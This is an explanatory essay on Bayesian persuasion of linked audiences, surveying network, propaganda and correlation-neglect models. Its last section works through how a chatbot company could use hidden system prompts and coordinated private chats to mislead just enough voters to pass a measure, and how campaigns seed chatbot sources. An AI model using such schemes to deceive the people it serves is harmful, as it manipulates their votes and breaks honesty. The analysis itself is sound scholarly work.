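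In a clique, everyone sees everyone else's messages. The theorem about cliques assumes at least two cliques of equal size, each with at least two members, and a critical mass above half of the audience but below all of it. If the members of each clique are numbered, the helpful links join all the number ones in a ring, all the number twos in another ring, and so on. Two members of the same clique then have different outside contacts, so neither sees everything the other sees. For three cliques of three customers and a critical mass of five, the value again rises from 5/6 to 14/15. This takes nine new links, doubling the number in the network.

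The clique theorem also requires that the critical mass not be a multiple of the clique size, a condition Kerman and colleagues omit. If the company needs six of the nine customers, it can mislead two whole cliques with probability 3/4, without misleading more customers than it needs. Its value is then 5/6, which is already the most it could get from nine isolated customers, so no link can help. The published proof assumes that a critical mass between half of the audience and all of it has no common divisor greater than 1 with the size of the audience, but six and nine are both divisible by three.

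With that correction, the theorem supports the paper's claim that closed groups can shield their members from a sender who tailors messages to individuals. The members of a clique act together, so the sender often has to mislead more of them than it needs. Links between cliques can remove this protection, even though each person then hears from more people.

### Audiences that no added link makes easier to mislead

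The hub theorem requires at least one person outside the hub's group. If one of the nine customers is linked to the other eight and there are no other links, the company's value is 13/15, or 87%. Any new link would join two of her followers, whose messages she already sees. She would still dominate everyone whatever links they added, so the company couldn't gain. The same is true when several people form a core, linked to each other and to everyone else, and there are no other links.

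In a second example, eight customers all have links to each other and the ninth is isolated. The company needs five, so it has to persuade the eight as if they were one person, and its value is 2/3. Suppose the ninth customer forms links to four of the eight. These four now see a report that the other four miss, which breaks some of the domination within the clique but still doesn't help the company. The audience now has three blocs: the four who see everything, the other four, and the ninth customer. The bloc that sees everything is too hard to persuade, so the company has to persuade the other two together, which it can do in at most half of the cases with bad software. If the ninth customer forms links to more or fewer than four people, at least five of the eight still see identical reports, and they are enough to decide the outcome.

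No new link can break any domination in the first example. The company still gains nothing in the second example, even though a new link does break some domination there. Kerman and colleagues leave open which natural, reasonably general conditions rule out a helpful link.

### What the sender has to know

Kerman and colleagues write that more interconnected receivers "can be more susceptible to manipulation". The word "can" matters because each theorem shows only that, for a certain kind of network, at least one set of added links helps the sender, not that a typical new link does. If persons 1 and 2 in the eight-person example had linked instead of persons 5 and 6, the hub would still have dominated both and the sender would have gained nothing. With every possible link in place, the sender's value is at its lowest.

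The sender must also know where the links are. Suppose it uses the coin-toss rule because it believes that persons 5 and 6 talk, but they don't. Person 5 then never does what the sender wants, the "tails" pattern misleads only three people, and the chance of success is 2/3. If the sender makes the opposite mistake, and uses the earlier rule for separate groups when the two do talk, the chance is again 2/3. One public message would have given the same chance without any knowledge of the network.

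*Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies a sender who doesn't know who will see which messages. In its main example, a seller advertises privately to three buyers, one of whom is very sceptical. When the product is bad, the seller's best private rule gives an expected payoff of about 0.9. If the sceptical buyer makes her message public, the payoff drops to about 0.002, because the others recognise a message the seller never sends about a good product. The seller can protect itself by sometimes sending discouraging messages about good products too. This keeps the rule persuasive after any single leak, but lowers the payoff with a bad product to about 0.22.

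The same thing can happen with the nine isolated customers. Suppose one of them, chosen at random, posts her report where everyone can read it, and the company has not planned for this. When the company sends its five "good" reports and four "bad" ones, the posted report is "bad" with probability 4/9, and then nobody adopts. The company's success rate with bad software falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, and its overall success rate falls from 93% to 67%, which is again the rate it gets with a public message.

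A sender who plans for leaks can do better than one who is surprised by them, but planning for them may greatly reduce the sender's payoff. Haghtalab and colleagues show that if each extra adopter is worth more to the sender than the last, protecting against any pattern of m leaks per person can divide the payoff by a factor that roughly doubles with each leak, up to about the number of receivers. In some cases, a number of leaks proportional to the logarithm of the audience size leaves the sender no better off than with public messages. If each extra adopter is worth less than the last, the factor grows only in proportion to m. A sender who needs a critical mass of adopters fits neither case, so these rates don't apply directly.

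The sender may not always need to know the full network. Liporace models a sender who knows only how the number of connections varies across the audience, and who must persuade one group without dissuading another that starts from a different prior. Kerman and colleagues say that a denser network can help the sender in that model too.

The results also depend on messages stopping after a fixed number of steps. In Galperti and Perego's model, a message travels along every path in the network. If the sender can write to everyone directly, added links can only shrink the set of outcomes it can bring about. If the four pairs and the single customer were joined into a circle, everyone would see every report, and the company's value would fall from 8/9 to 2/3 instead of rising to 14/15. Links can help in their model if the sender can write to only some people. A new link may open a second route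 to someone the sender cannot reach directly, and the sender can then split a secret between the two routes.

Even a sender with a perfect map of the network may struggle to find its best rule for choosing messages. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* proves that finding this rule is NP-hard for a sender with separate critical-mass targets in different parts of the audience, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is tractable for the same sender if all messages are public or all are private.

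A social media platform is an obvious candidate for a sender with a good map of the network, and it can also influence which links form. Kerman and colleagues suggest that "people you may know" features might create the kind of links that help a sender, and they see a risk to democracy if the platform has its own agenda. This is a conjecture. They cite research on how such features work and on the many links they create, but they have no data on whether those links break information domination or make anyone easier to persuade. Unlike the rings in the clique theorem, which join people who have no contacts in common, a feature that proposes friends of friends links people who already share contacts, and such links may create domination as well as break it.

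## Propaganda, selective sharing and double counting: three other models of a linked audience

In the theorem about links, each person sees for free everything her neighbours receive and draws the right conclusion from it. Links affect the sender differently if people have to pay for news, pass on only what convinced them, or count the same story several times.

### News that costs something to follow

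*Persuasion on Networks* (Egorov and Sonin, 2020) models people who can either pay to hear the sender directly or hope that a friend passes the message on. The version described here comes from *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (Sonin, 2025), which replaces the earlier paper. The sender is an authoritarian leader who wants as many citizens as possible to support her. She doesn't need to reach a critical mass, and every subscriber to the state media gets the same report. The links between citizens matter to her only because following the news takes money or time. Otherwise they wouldn't matter, just as they don't matter to a company that wants as many adopters as possible.

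The leader is either competent or incompetent. A citizen gets a payoff of 1 for supporting a competent leader or opposing an incompetent one, and 0 otherwise. The state media always report a competent leader as competent, and they report an incompetent one as competent with probability s, which Sonin calls the slant. Citizens know the slant, and each decides whether to subscribe at a cost c.

Let p be the prior probability that the leader is competent, and suppose it is below one half. Without news, a citizen opposes the leader and is right with probability 1 − p. If she follows the report, she is right with probability p + (1 − p)(1 − s). The report is therefore worth the difference to her:

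V = p − (1 − p)s

A report is worth less the more slanted it is. A citizen with no friends subscribes if the report's value V is at least its cost c, so the highest slant she will pay for is (p − c)/(1 − p). With a prior p of 0.4 and a cost c of 0.1, this is 0.3/0.6, or one half. At that slant, she supports the leader with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%.

Now suppose two citizens are friends, and a subscriber's report reaches the other with probability t. Both will subscribe only if each prefers subscribing to waiting for a free copy, which requires V − c ≥ tV, or V ≥ c/(1 − t). As t rises, the leader has to reduce the slant to keep both subscribing. She can instead let only one citizen subscribe. That citizen has nobody to get a free copy from, so the slant can return to one half, but the other citizen may not hear the report and will then oppose the leader.

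With the same prior and cost, the leader's best choices are:

| Chance that a friend passes the report on | Subscribers | Slant | Average support for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 25% | 2 | 44% | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 60% |
| Just under 59% | 2 | 26% | 56% |
| 75% | 1 | 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 70% |

In this model, propaganda works best when friends either never pass on the leader's report or always do. When they sometimes pass it on, the leader has to publish a more honest report or accept a smaller audience. The leader is the only source of news, so citizens gain this protection without an independent press.

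Sonin proves that the same pattern holds for any prior and cost that make persuasion possible, and extends the result to larger groups in which everyone is linked. A leader who could also choose how freely citizens talk would choose either no communication or completely free communication. Sonin connects the first choice to Hannah Arendt's remark that totalitarian leaders can expect complete loyalty only from isolated people, and to how the Soviet government discouraged social activity outside official channels. These examples are illustrations, and Sonin does not test the model against data.

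### Why the best-connected person may be the wrong target

The best-connected person has the weakest reason to pay for a subscription because she has the most friends who might give her a free copy, even though a leader might be expected to want her to subscribe so that the news spreads from the centre.

Suppose three citizens in a line have the same prior and cost, and friends pass the report on 40% of the time. The leader does best if the two at the ends subscribe and the one in the middle relies on them. The slant can then be 47%, and average support is 60%. For the middle citizen to subscribe too, the leader would have to cut the slant to 20%, because someone with two subscribing friends has a 64% chance of getting a free copy from them. Average support would fall to 52%. If only the middle citizen subscribed, average support would be 42%.

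Sonin proves a general version for a star, a network whose only links connect one central person to everyone else. The central person subscribes only if messages travel so badly that everyone subscribes, or so well that nobody else needs to. The advantage of targeting people at the edge remains even if citizens know only how many friends they have, not the whole network. In that case, those with few friends subscribe and those with many wait for a copy.

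The effect of an added link also depends on how well messages travel. Suppose that the two citizens at the ends of the line become friends:

- If friends pass the report on 40% of the time, each end citizen's chance of a free copy from the other rises from 16% to about 50%. The leader has to cut the slant from 47% to 34%, and average support drops from 60% to 53%.
- If they pass it on 80% of the time, only the middle citizen subscribes, with or without the new link. The link gives each of the others a second route to the report, and average support rises from 61% to 67%.
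- If they pass it on only 20% of the time, all three subscribe either way. The link changes nothing, because the middle citizen's two friends already limited the slant.

In Sonin's model, following the news takes money or effort, and all of these results depend on that. If it took neither, average support would be 80% in every row of the table, and the network would have no effect. The model is therefore of little use for studying messages that people see without trying.

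Sonin also relaxes the commitment assumption. Suppose that with some probability the leader can overrule her editors and have them print "competent" regardless of the facts. Citizens care only about the total chance of a false report, and in the two-citizen example they won't subscribe if it exceeds 50%, even if they never talk to each other. If she overrules the editors 20% of the time, the slant she plans for the other 80% has to fall from 50% to 37.5%. If she overrules them more than half of the time, nobody subscribes and she persuades no one.

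### Messages that travel only if they persuade

A customer is more likely to forward an advertisement if it convinces her. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) models this kind of selective sharing. The audience is very large and contains believers, who would do what the sender wants without further information, and sceptics, who would not. The sender can either broadcast a message publicly or give it to a few chosen people and let it spread. A person passes it on if and only if it persuades her to act as the sender wants. Someone who sees no message can't tell whether the sender sent none or sent one that didn't reach her.

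The sender wants sceptics to hear its news and believers to hear nothing, since news can only dissuade believers. A social network might seem to make this possible, because the sender can start the message among sceptics.

Zhang shows that where a message starts usually doesn't affect who sees it. In a large random network, a message reaches a substantial share of people only if it enters the giant component, the connected cluster that contains a sizeable fraction of the population. Once it does, believers and sceptics are equally likely to see it if they are equally well connected, wherever it started.

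The sender can then get the same result with a public message. Suppose people with a certain number of contacts would see a shared message 60% of the time. If the sender instead broadcasts the message, but only 60% as often, each of these people sees it as often as before and draws the same conclusion from seeing it or not seeing it. Zhang uses this to prove that public messages are at least as good as shared ones for a sender who wants the highest average support or who likes risk.

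This remains true if people mostly have like-minded friends, a pattern called homophily, as long as believers are at least as well connected as sceptics. Homophily helps a message spread among believers when it persuades only them, but it doesn't help the sender inform sceptics while keeping that information from believers.

### When sharing beats a broadcast

The clearest exception is an audience in which the sceptics have many more contacts than the believers. Suppose half of the audience are believers with a prior of 2/3, the other half are sceptics with a prior of 1/3, and the sender's prior is 1/2. Each person acts as the sender wants if their belief is at least 1/2.

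With a public message, the sender can get at most 75% support on average, for example by sending "good" whenever the state is good and half the time when it is bad. Everyone acts after "good", and nobody acts otherwise. But if the sceptics are all connected to each other and the believers have no contacts, the sender can give the same message to a few sceptics and let it spread. The believers hear nothing and always act, while the sceptics act 75% of the time, so average support rises to 87.5%.

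Another exception arises when the sender dislikes risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that a message that spreads has a 60% chance of reaching each person, however many contacts she has. In Zhang's model, people with more contacts are more likely to see it, and they know this. The sender uses the same rule as before. A believer who sees nothing thinks she may have missed the message, so her belief falls only from 67% to 53%, and she still acts. Support is 80% when the sender sends the message and 50% when it doesn't.

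Average support is 72.5%, slightly below the 75% from a broadcast, but support never collapses. This suits, for example, a sender who gains nothing from support above 80%. That sender's best public message never loses the believers but wins over the sceptics only half of the time. If support above 80% counts as 80%, that public message averages 65%, so the shared message is better.

A sender that needs a critical mass may also prefer sharing, if the believers alone are almost enough. Suppose it needs 60% of the audience. A public message succeeds at most 75% of the time. The sender can instead release a lukewarm report to the believers, always when the state is bad and half the time when it is good. A believer who reads it drops to a belief of exactly 50%, so she still acts and passes it on. A sceptic who reads it drops to 20% and does neither.

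Suppose that the report reaches 70% of the sceptics through believers they know. The other 30% take not seeing it as a good sign, and their belief rises from 33% to 52%, so they act. Even when the report is circulating, all the believers and 30% of the sceptics act, which is 65% of the audience, and the sender succeeds every time.

More links could help or hurt this sender. If the lukewarm report reached fewer than two thirds of the sceptics, those who saw nothing would not be reassured enough to act. If it reached 85%, so few sceptics would miss it that only 57.5% of the audience would act when the report was circulating.

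Zhang defends the sharing rule with evidence that people who took up microfinance were more likely to tell others about it. This evidence is indirect, and people also share things to warn each other. Zhang therefore considers another rule, under which people also pass on bad news if it agrees with their own decision, and finds that the results still hold.

The assumption that only one message circulates is harder to relax, because the model may have no stable outcome with two. Suppose a sceptic receives good news, a believer receives bad news, and the two are linked. If the sceptic shares the good news, the believer might find the two messages together persuasive and share the bad news in return. That could change the sceptic's mind, in which case she would not have shared the good news.

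### Evidence in pieces

A sender who can give different messages to different people has another way to inform sceptics without putting believers off. *Persuasion in Networks* (Liporace, 2021), which has the same title as Zhang's paper, uses the example of a drug company promoting a product as an alternative to a COVID-19 vaccine. People who oppose vaccines would buy it without evidence. People who favour vaccines need convincing, and their friends may see any evidence the company shows them. In the model, neighbours see each other's messages in full, whether or not the messages persuaded anyone.

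The company can split its evidence into pieces that reveal little on their own. Suppose two sceptics are linked to each other, each is also linked to one believer, and the priors are the same as in the last example. If the state is good, the sender tosses one coin and sends both sceptics the result. If the state is bad, the sender tosses a separate coin for each sceptic.

The sceptics see both results. The two results always match if the state is good and match half the time if it is bad, so a match raises a sceptic's belief that the state is good to exactly 1/2, and she acts. Each believer sees only one result, which reveals nothing by itself, as with secret sharing. The believers always act and the sceptics act 75% of the time, so average support is 87.5%. The sender could not do better by writing privately to people who never talk to each other.

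Without the link between the two sceptics, each believer would see everything that the sceptic next to her sees, and the sender's best average would be 75%. Adding the link helps the sender. If all four people were linked, the believers would also see both coins, and the average would fall back to 75%. Liporace likewise concludes that, in networks where everyone in a group has the same number of sceptical contacts, links among sceptics can help the sender, while links between sceptics and believers hurt it.

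The method works less well on irregular networks. A sceptic with too few sceptical friends never sees enough pieces to be persuaded, and people with too many such friends discover the bad state too often. The sender can't tailor the pieces to each person because it doesn't know how many contacts each has. If everyone starts with the same prior, splitting the evidence like this is never better than a public message.

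### One story counted several times

Everyone in these models recognises when a message is a repeat, so no one commits correlation neglect, the mistake of treating repeated reports from one source as independent evidence.

Suppose that a customer believes with probability 1/3 that a company's software is good, so her odds are 1 to 2. She reads a favourable report that is twice as likely to appear if the software is good as if it is bad. Her odds become 2 to 2, and her belief should be 1/2. If three friends each send her this report, her belief should still be 1/2, because the second and third copies add no information. If she counts the report three times, however, she multiplies her original odds by 2 × 2 × 2 to get 8 to 2, and her belief rises to 0.8.

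Many people make this mistake in laboratory experiments. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown quantity from several reports, some of which drew on a common source. On their scale, 0 means a person allows for the overlap correctly and 1 means she ignores it completely. The median was 0.68 among 47 subjects who saw overlapping reports, and 0.05 among 47 who saw independent ones. Higher pay barely helped, as the median in a better-paid group was 0.65. But the median fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task, so people seem to have trouble spotting or untangling the overlap when the set of reports is complicated.

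Most subjects were close to one end of the scale or the other, so the median describes few of them well. A sender who needs a critical mass may therefore have to persuade only the people who double count.

Some evidence also comes from a field experiment on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Huang, Jiang and Lu (2025), in *Correlation Neglect on Social Media*, showed college students redundant negative posts about civil service jobs. Compared with a control group, the students' views of these jobs became more negative by 0.16 standard deviations, a small shift, but the students were also 11% less likely to register for the civil service exams.

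Double counting removes the limit on how much links can help a sender. The company succeeded 93% of the time when the nine software customers, whose prior was 1/3, were isolated, but only 67% of the time when all were linked.

Now suppose that each of the nine linked customers gets the same report, sees all nine copies, and counts each copy as separate evidence. To double a customer's odds that the software is good, the nine copies together need a likelihood ratio of 2, so each copy needs a ratio of only about 1.08. The company can therefore report bad software as "good" almost 93% of the time, and it succeeds 95% of the time overall. This network protected the customers best when they reasoned correctly, but with double counting it is slightly better for the company than no network at all.

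On the circle, the company can't fail, because it can use its pattern of two "bad" reports every time the software is bad, instead of 90% of the time. The five customers who see three "good" reports treat them as independent signals, which is just enough to make them adopt.

### A biased newspaper and well-connected voters

Friends repeat what they have read, but they also add things they know themselves, which may make the sender's job harder. Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg (2021), in *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect*, studied whether the repetition or the added information has the stronger effect. In their model, a newspaper wants voters to re-elect a government that is either competent or incompetent. It sends everyone the same report, and each voter also gets some independent information. She combines the two into a message for her friends. Every extra friend therefore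 gives her one new piece of information and one more copy of the newspaper's report.

The 2019 working paper by Denter and colleagues sets out the model in full. At its best policy, the newspaper always praises a competent government and praises an incompetent one with probability b. It sets b so that its praise wins just enough votes for an incompetent government, which means that b is also the chance that such a government wins. Suppose that every voter reads m messages, including her own, and votes for the government at a belief of 1/2 or more. If she counts every copy of the report as new evidence, their condition for b reduces to

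b = e^(−2μ²) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/m)

Here p is the prior probability that the government is competent, and μ measures how informative each voter's own evidence is. If the formula gives more than 1, the government wins even without the newspaper's help. Voters who recognise the copies count the report only once. For them, b = e^(−2mμ²) × p/(1 − p), which falls quickly as m grows.

With μ = 0.5, a voter's own information points the right way 69% of the time. The chance that an incompetent government wins is then:

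| Messages each voter reads | Prior 1/3, double counting | Prior 2/3, double counting | Prior 1/3, no double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 48% | 76% | 11% |
| 11 | 57% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Very many | 61% | 61% | 0% |

If voters double count, more connections help the newspaper when voters start out opposed to the government and hurt it when they start out in favour. This is because a voter counts her prior, which is her initial view of the government, only once, so it matters less the more messages she reads.

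With very many messages, the outcome depends only on whether a typical message favours the government or counts against it. Each message combines the report's praise with a friend's own information, which on average counts against an incompetent government. The newspaper can keep the typical message favourable by making its praise informative enough, which for μ = 0.5 means praising an incompetent government no more than 61% of the time. Denter and colleagues show that this limit is the same for any required vote share strictly between 0% and 100%.

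The voters don't have to be completely naive for this to happen. If they count each additional copy of the newspaper's report as half a piece of evidence, an incompetent government still wins 37% of the time in the limit. But if they ignore further copies after a certain number, the figure falls to zero, because their friends' own information keeps adding up and the newspaper's report doesn't. The laboratory results don't show which assumption better describes people on a social network, where they may see the same story from dozens of contacts.

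### Unlimited repetition

The voters' own information limits the newspaper. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) considers a single receiver who has no information of their own and neglects the correlation between signals. It proves that a sender who can send any number of signals can make this receiver believe anything the sender wants, even something different in each state. The sender can produce the same belief in both states by repeating itself, but generally needs a more complicated pattern of related messages to produce different beliefs.

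Suppose a report always reads "good" if the product is good, and reads "good" 95% of the time if it is bad. One copy reading "good" raises a receiver's belief that the product is good only from 33% to about 34%. But a receiver who counts 60 copies of that report as separate evidence ends up 92% sure. The sender can produce this belief every time the product is good and 95% of the time when it is bad.

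Here, beliefs no longer have to average to the prior, a requirement that limited the prosecutor. In an earlier draft, Levy and colleagues (2018) show that the sender can move the receiver's average belief in any direction, and that plain repetition is the best method in the familiar case of binary utilities.

This doesn't require links between receivers, because the sender produces all the copies itself, as someone with many fake accounts might. Links matter when the sender can publish a message only once or twice and relies on other people to repeat it.

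The answers on density differ because different things travel along the links:

| Model | What passes along a link | When more links help the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Sonin | The sender's report, with some probability | When friends usually pass it on; at moderate probabilities, a new link can hurt |
| Zhang | The sender's message, if it persuaded the person passing it on | When they connect sceptics much better than believers, and sometimes when the sender needs a critical mass |
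| Liporace | Every message a neighbour receives | When they join sceptics to each other and not to believers |
| Denter and colleagues | A copy of the sender's report, mixed with the neighbour's own information | When voters double count and start out opposed to what the sender wants |

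## A chatbot company in the sender's role

Suppose a company's chatbot talks privately with 1,001 people who are about to vote on a measure. The company wants the measure to pass, which takes 501 votes. The measure is either good or bad for the voters. Each voter initially believes there is a 0.3 probability that it is good, and votes for it if she puts that probability at 0.5 or more when she votes.

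The sender in Kerman and colleagues' theorem would win this vote 90% of the time if the users never talked to each other, and just as often on many networks. But this sender commits to a rule that everyone knows, coordinates its messages across receivers, knows who talks to whom, and has no rival. A chatbot company may lack one or more of these advantages, and the effect of links between its users depends on which ones it has.

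### Coordinating a thousand private chats

Like the judge, each user follows a favourable message only if the company sends it to her in at most 3/7 of the cases in which the measure is bad. When the measure is bad, the company can therefore mislead at most 1,001 × 3/7 = 429 users on average. To make the most of this limit, it has to plan all the chats together. If the measure is good, the chatbot gives everyone the favourable message. If it is bad, then with probability 429/501, or 86%, the chatbot gives the favourable message to 501 users chosen at random and tells the other 500 the truth. Otherwise it tells everyone the truth. The measure passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.86, or 90%.

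A chatbot does not coordinate its conversations like this by default, because the language model behind it generates each one separately. Suppose that when the measure is bad, each chat is favourable with probability 3/7, independently of the others. The company still misleads 429 users on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority is more than 4.5 standard deviations above that average, so the company reaches one only about three times in a million and in practice wins only when the measure is good.

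| What the company does | Success when the measure is bad | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates private messages | 86% | 90% |
| Gives everyone the same message | 43% | 60% |
| Leaves each chat to chance | Almost 0% | 30% |

In a committee of three, a sender who drew the messages independently did only about two percentage points worse than one who used a public message. With 1,001 users the difference is 30 points.

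Coordination is probably the easiest of the four advantages for a company to get. A chatbot's operator can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. The company could pick 501 accounts at random and use a different system prompt for them, much as websites show different versions of a page to different visitors.

### When users compare chats

Suppose that a user of the uncoordinated chatbot reads four friends' chats as well as her own. If the company keeps its rule, she can infer from a single unfavourable chat that the measure is bad. When the measure is bad, the company therefore misleads her only if all five chats are favourable. The probability of that is (3/7)⁵, or 1.4%, compared with 43% if she reads only her own chat. If every user reads five chats, the company misleads about 14 users on average instead of 429. Links hurt this sender if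 it wants as many votes as possible, but they barely change its chance of a majority, which was already close to zero when the measure is bad.

A company that expected the comparisons could make its chatbot less honest. If each chat about a bad measure is favourable 84% of the time, the probability of five favourable chats in a row is 3/7, and reading all five brings a user's belief to exactly 0.5. The company again misleads each user about a bad measure 43% of the time. It also benefits because friends read many of the same chats, so they tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

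The gain is easiest to calculate if the users form closed groups whose members read all of each other's chats:

| How users share chats | Share of chats that favour a bad measure | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 43% | 30% |
| In 143 groups of 7 | 89% | 33% |
| In 7 groups of 143 | 99.4% | 54% |
| All together | 99.9% | 60% |

In all of these cases, the users, not the company, coordinate the chats by pooling what they hear, so more links raise the company's chance of success. But this works only if the company knows how many chats each user reads, and even the best case in the table is no better for the company than a public message.

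A company can in effect send a public message by writing one system prompt for everyone. It decides once, for all users, whether the chatbot will make the favourable case, and the chatbot then gives each user the same facts. The wording may differ from chat to chat, but a user learns nothing new from a friend's chat. The company therefore succeeds 60% of the time, however its users are linked.

### Knowing who talks to whom

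As with the four pairs of customers, the coordinated rule does badly if the company overlooks the links between users. If each user compares chats with just one friend without the company's knowledge, only about 250 of the 501 users still vote for a bad measure. The company's success rate then drops from 90% to 30%, below the 60% it would have had with one system prompt for everyone.

With a map of the network, the company can use the same kind of pattern as on the circle of nine customers. If each user on a large ring shares chats with the two nearest people on each side, the company can give the favourable case for a bad measure to 505 people in a row. The two at each end learn the truth from a neighbour outside the row, which leaves 501 misled. The company again succeeds 90% of the time.

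The company may not need a list of every friendship for this. If it knew only that people mostly talk to others in their own town, it could give whole towns the same message. It could also try to mislead 551 people instead of 501, in case up to 50 of them hear the truth elsewhere. By the budget calculation, it would still succeed about 85% of the time, provided it includes each user equally often. A rough map of communities might therefore be nearly as useful as the complete network that Kerman and colleagues assume.

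A company that only runs a chatbot can see its users' chats but not who they share them with. Meta knows more about its users' connections because it runs Facebook and Instagram as well as an AI assistant, but a Facebook friendship does not show whether two people ever discuss what the assistant told them.

### A rule that users cannot see

The calculations so far assume that users know how often the chatbot would favour a bad measure. A real user sees only her own conversation, and the company can change the system prompt at any time. Economists call communication cheap talk when the sender can say anything without penalty and is not bound by any rule.

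Like the prosecutor without commitment, the company would then make the favourable case every time. Users who are suspicious enough to expect this ignore the chatbot, so the measure fails even when it is good. Users who wrongly believe that the company follows the 3/7 rule vote for the measure every time, which is more often than the theorem allows.

Commitment can also be partial, as it was for Sonin's leader, who could sometimes overrule her editors. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) uses a similar model, in which an announced rule binds the sender with a known probability. The rest of the time, the sender can secretly choose a different message. A company with this chance always makes the favourable case, and users ignore the chatbot if they hear a false favourable case more than 3/7 of the time. So with one message for everyone, the rule has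 to bind the company at least 4/7 (57%) of the time. Above that threshold, the company can offset its cheating by announcing a more honest rule, and the measure passes 60% of the time, as before.

A company that coordinates private chats could succeed with even less commitment. If it misleads only 501 random users whenever it breaks the rule, each user is misled in about half of those cases. By the same calculation, the rule has to bind the company in only about 14% of cases. But users would have to trust the company not to mislead more people than it needs to.

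Fréchette and colleagues tested the role of commitment in the laboratory with 384 subjects. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. With these odds, theory says that the announced rule must bind the sender at least half of the time for communication to work. The table shows how closely the receivers' guesses followed the ball's colour when senders were free to lie, with 0 meaning no correlation and 1 a perfect one:

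| How often the rule binds the sender | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The subjects responded to commitment in the direction the theory predicts, but much less strongly. Receivers relied more on the announced rule when it was more likely to bind. In a simpler version with full commitment, receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the rule and the message together justified it, and 11% of the time when it wasn't justified. About 35% of senders' choices resembled the theory's best rule, while 29% revealed nearly everything and 24% nearly nothing. The published version, *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), attributes part of the gap to "commitment blindness", which leads some senders to reveal too little when they are free to lie.

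These receivers saw the sender's rule on a screen, with the exact probability of each message. Chatbot users see no such rule. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, argue that a company commits itself when it releases a model with fixed weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Users can then try the model and learn how helpful it is. This is plausible for questions that people ask often and whose answers they can check, but less plausible for a single vote. Fixed weights also don't stop a company from changing the system prompt. Publishing the prompt would help only if users could tell that everyone's chatbot runs on the published version.

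A persuader can also describe its own rule during the conversation. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models do this with listeners that were mostly other models. For example, a model might say that if a car was bad, there was an 80% chance that the seller would lie about it. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was given the listener's priors and payoffs and spelled out the calculation, it won agreement in 98% of cases, compared with 56% using ordinary rhetoric. When it had to work out the priors and payoffs itself, it won agreement in 87% of cases with the same method and 86% with rhetoric, but in 96% with a version of the method in everyday language.

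The persuader did not have to follow the rule it described. A dishonest seller could claim to lie 20% of the time as easily as 80%, so a careful listener should not trust the description. The high success rates suggest that the receiving models did trust it.

### Rival chatbots

A rival that wants the opposite outcome can defeat a carefully designed rule. In the trial, the prosecutor's "guilty" report leaves the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 0.5. A defence lawyer who could order a further test would choose one that usually lowers this belief to 0.49 and occasionally raises it to 1. The judge would then acquit in 98% of the cases in which she would have convicted. The prosecutor could respond with another test, and one lawyer or the other would always have a reason to order more until the judge knew the truth.

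Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that with two states and directly opposed senders, every equilibrium reveals the state if at least one sender has a real stake in what the receiver believes. In the voting example, a company facing such an opponent would win only the 30% of votes in which the measure is good. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, show that more competition tends to bring out more information, whether or not the senders' interests are opposed. In their model, any sender can choose evidence correlated in any way with the others' evidence.

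The number of rivals matters less than whether they want different things. A second prosecutor who also wants convictions could not improve on the first one's rule, so they would have no reason to reveal more. Several AI companies that all oppose the same regulation would be in a similar position.

The laboratory evidence is weaker than the theorem about opposed senders. *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021) compared one sender with two competing ones and reported that the two together revealed more, though not everything, and that the receivers earned more.

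People often use only one chatbot, so they may never see both sides' evidence. Collina and colleagues show that competition can still protect a user who tests all the chatbots and then picks the best, if some weighted average of the companies' goals is close to the user's own. In their example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also prefers its own drug. If all the relevant drug companies offer a system, these preferences cancel out in the average, and in equilibrium the doctor does about as well as she would with an unbiased system. If only one company offers a system, nothing cancels its preference.

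When a chatbot has many users, personalization can even help them. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), companies that tailor their chatbots must compete for each user separately, and under a similar condition every user does well. If each company must offer everyone the same chatbot, it may withhold useful information from all users to avoid an outcome it dislikes for some of them. There are then equilibria in which nobody learns anything useful. In the single-sender model, by contrast, personalization serves the company, which prefers to send private messages.

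But the guarantee for tailored chatbots assumes that a company's payoff is roughly a sum over users. That assumption fails for a company that needs 501 votes, because the 501st vote adds a great deal to its payoff and later votes add nothing. The result therefore does not rule out the sender in Kerman and colleagues' theorem, even in a competitive market.

These models of competition also leave out conversations between users. If two friends use chatbots from companies with opposed interests, a link between them exposes each to evidence they would not have seen alone. Such links could protect users even where links between customers of the same company would not.

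### Outsiders who shape the answers

Someone other than the company that runs the chatbot can also be the sender. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how American political campaigns try to influence what chatbots tell voters. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office, built a system that shows candidates what chatbots say about them. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots had almost no information about the contest. He got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that AI developers use.

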